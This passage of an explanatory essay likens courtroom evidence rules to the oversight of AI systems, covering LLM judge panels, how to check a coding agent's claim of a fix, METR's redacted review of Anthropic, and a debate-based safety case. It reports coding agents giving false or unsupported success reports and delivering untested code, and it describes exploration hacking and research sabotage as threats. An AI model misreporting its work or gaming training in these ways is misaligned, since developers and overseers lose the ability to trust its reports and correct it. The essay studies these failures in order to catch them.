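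where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4.

Suppose one judge makes 1,000 of these choices and gets 80 wrong. A second judge with the same accuracy would repeat about six of those errors if its own errors were independent, but about 48 with a correlation of 0.56. Hard questions don't seem to explain this overlap, because the correlation barely changed when the researchers adjusted for difficulty, as measured by how smaller models did.

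Mixing large and small models helped somewhat. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading judges alone (93.3%). On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better than those three. Using a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two models built for scoring and found that their errors largely overlapped with those of language models.

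An opposing expert should bring different evidence as well as a different opinion. If two models have learned the same error, their answers will match, but a model that checks the original document can find the mistake.

### Disclosure, burden and untested claims

Pretrial disclosure carries over better than any other safeguard. The subpostmasters the Post Office prosecuted needed fault logs they couldn't get, but an AI agent's commands, files and results are easy to record. The record should come from the software that runs the agent, because the agent's own summary is what is in dispute.

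Whoever wants others to rely on a claim usually controls these records, which is a good reason to give them the burden of proof. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended seeking public comment on a similar amendment to the federal rules. Unless the rules say otherwise, the party offering evidence would have to prove that any fact its admissibility depends on is more likely than not true. Marshall's group wanted to require proof that a computer was reliable only if the disclosed records raised a doubt. This makes sense for ordinary software that rarely fails, but AI agents falsely report success often enough that their reports already warrant doubt.

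Exclusion has to change more, because a judge can keep evidence from the jury, but an overseer has usually read the claim already and still has to act. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the overseer rejects any claim that hasn't passed enough checks by the time limit. A claim rejected this way hasn't been established, but it may still be true.

How confident the overseer should be before acting on a claim depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a claim gains £1,000 if it is true and costs £9,000 if it is false. Acting is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be true. If the overseer can reverse the action, so that a mistake costs only £500, the threshold falls to about 33%.

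### A coding agent says the fault is fixed

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. A coding agent works on the problem overnight, and in the morning the developer reads its report: "Fixed the double-charge fault. All tests pass."

Reports like this often contain false or unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one such claim in 162 of them (37%). In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said this would solve the problem. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment.

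The shop's developer should first divide the report into claims that someone can check, and ask about each before showing the agent any logs.

| Claim | What to ask | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found the cause | How did you reproduce the fault before changing the code? | A log of the fault happening in the old version |
| The change fixes it | What happens now if you repeat the same steps? | The same steps, run on the new version |
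| The tests passed | How many tests ran, failed or were skipped? | The original test output |
| These were all the tests | Which tests did you leave out or edit? | The full list of tests and any changes to them |
| The results apply to the delivered code | Which version did you test? | Identifiers for the tested and delivered versions |

It is easy to forget to check whether the program an agent delivers is the one it tested. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both trial cases, but the file it delivered was different from every version it had run.

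Tests that pass can also be too weak to show much. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), one agent reported that its single test passed, but its code failed all three of the researcher's hidden tests. Agents changed test files in 445 of the 504 steps in that experiment, but the task asked for new tests, so an edited test file is not suspicious in itself. The researcher found no case in which an agent had marked a test to be skipped, or in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. The developer should still run the original tests as well as the agent's.

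When an AI agent says it has fixed a fault in a program, the most useful test is one that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. If it passes on both, it doesn't detect the fault. A fault that occurs only occasionally has to be tested many times. If the old version charged twice for one payment in 50, there is a 13% chance of seeing 100 normal payments in a row even if the agent fixed nothing. It takes 149 normal payments in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

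#### What a second system adds

A second AI system checking a report should also get the records and clear instructions about what to look for. Yang and colleagues compared two checkers that used GPT-6 Astra and had the same records. One was asked only to find unfaithful claims. The other also had a list of common problems, such as claiming more success than the tests showed. The second checker scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the first. The same researchers wrote the list and labelled the reports, which may have helped the second checker, but specific instructions still seem worth having.

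The second system should also write its own tests to try to break the new code. The developer can rerun any test that fails, so the second system can't win just by sounding convincing. This avoids much of the trouble seen in debate training, where critics learned to invent objections.

Adding more agents to do the work is less useful. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate part of a review, the agents covered more of the files, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. The extra agents were there to help with the review, not to challenge it.

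Even a good challenger may share a blind spot with the first agent. Both might assume that two identical charges within a minute are always a mistake, so neither would test what happens when a customer deliberately buys the same thing twice. Someone who knows the shop's customers should therefore supply some of the test cases.

#### Who has to prove what

Whoever wants to release the new code should have to provide the records and a test that failed before the change and passes after it. Only then should the challenger have to point to a particular failure or an important untested case. A general warning that software contains bugs should not be enough, as it wasn't for Anderson.

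If the double charge happened only once, while a bank's computers were unusually slow, and nobody can reproduce it, the developer should change the report to say that the agent altered the payment code and nobody knows whether this fixed the fault. The shop could try the new version on 1% of payments, watch for double charges and refund any that occur. If the software controlled an insulin pump, such a trial would be much harder to justify, and the untested change should stay out of use.

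The correction needs to go into the project's records too. Yang and colleagues point out that agents often resume work in a new session and rely on notes about earlier sessions. A false "fixed" in those notes could mislead every agent that reads them.

Developers can save some effort by checking claims of success first. In AgentSWE, all nine unsupported final reports claimed that the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate for admissions could be as high as 13%. Courts also tend to trust statements against the speaker's interest, and allow some of them despite the hearsay rule. This reason for trust applies best to admissions that an agent volunteers, since models sometimes confess falsely when asked to confess.

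### What METR saw and the public did not

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently got access to secrets at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, on terms that resemble a protective order. It was investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

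METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

Outsiders can dispute those figures, but they can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This disclosure is a valuable safeguard because readers at least know that the published evidence is incomplete.

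Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason to withhold it, since publishing it might add to the acceleration METR was investigating. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that some safety information could help malicious actors, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions.

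Under the protective order in *Pickett*, a judge set the terms, and the experts who saw the code worked for the defendant. Anthropic, by contrast, decided what METR could publish, and METR was not working for anyone with an interest in proving the company wrong. A trial judge can also look at secret evidence before ruling, while the public and most lawmakers have to rely on METR's judgment.

Even so, METR's access allowed a challenge that nobody without it could have made. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private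 figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The terms have also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it made no redactions. The next improvement would be to let someone other than the company settle disputes about what to redact, as EU law does for trade secrets in credit scoring. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report from Anthropic.

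### A safety case with targets

A developer can make its claims easier to challenge by stating exactly what they depend on. One way is to write a safety case, which sets out the developer's reasons for thinking a system is safe in a particular use and the evidence for them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

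In their plan, the company trains the system through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another does research in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which the company resets the datacentre. The company has to defend four claims, and an outsider could attack each of them:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies. This would be false if a debater had avoided trying certain strategies so that training could not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. One test is to train the opponent further while keeping the first debater fixed. If the first debater starts losing much more often, the claim is in doubt.
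2. Debaters that play this well make mistakes in no more than a small, known share of cases. An outsider could look for obfuscated arguments that win, or for questions on which human judges are consistently wrong.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, *ε*, while the system is in use. An outsider could check a random sample of recent answers.
4. Errors at this rate can't cause unacceptable harm. If *ε* is 0.1% and the system answers 10,000 questions, the company has to tolerate about ten errors. An outsider could try to show that one particular error would be disastrous.

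The second claim shows why details matter. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, and the paper on that method later had to correct its own theorem. Anyone with the right training could have found the mistake, because the proof was public. The other three claims depend much more on the company's private records, so an outsider would need access like METR's to test them.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and they list exploration hacking among the unsolved problems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally. Engineers in industries with long experience of dangerous technology use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI safety cases tend to justify a system after it has been built. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it covers training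 and continued use. But a company that has spent a great deal on a system has a reason to accept its own argument, so someone else should try to refute it.

### Disputes and inquiries

Some people object that courtroom methods are the wrong model for AI oversight. A trial settles a dispute between parties over a fairly definite question, such as whether Misra stole £75,000. Each side looks for evidence that helps it, and nobody has to investigate a possibility that helps neither. Scientists trying to understand a new danger may not yet know which questions to ask.

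Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence by forming hypotheses, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can, as other scientists do.

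This is a good objection to holding a debate too early. If a company says only that its safety practices are adequate, two debaters could argue about the word "adequate" for a long time without learning anything about the practices. The objection is weaker in the coding example, where the claim is specific and the developer has to decide whether to release the code.

Inquiry also needs people who look for mistakes in each other's work. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are better at evaluating other people's arguments than their own. Scientists use peer review and replication for much the same reason. Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. Her proposal therefore still allows for opponents, but it gives them more evidence and doesn't require them to defend a fixed position.

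An earlier METR review shows the advantage of that freedom. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed that the risk was very low because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR could report both its criticism of the evidence and its agreement with the conclusion, while a lawyer for either side would have had a reason to leave one out.
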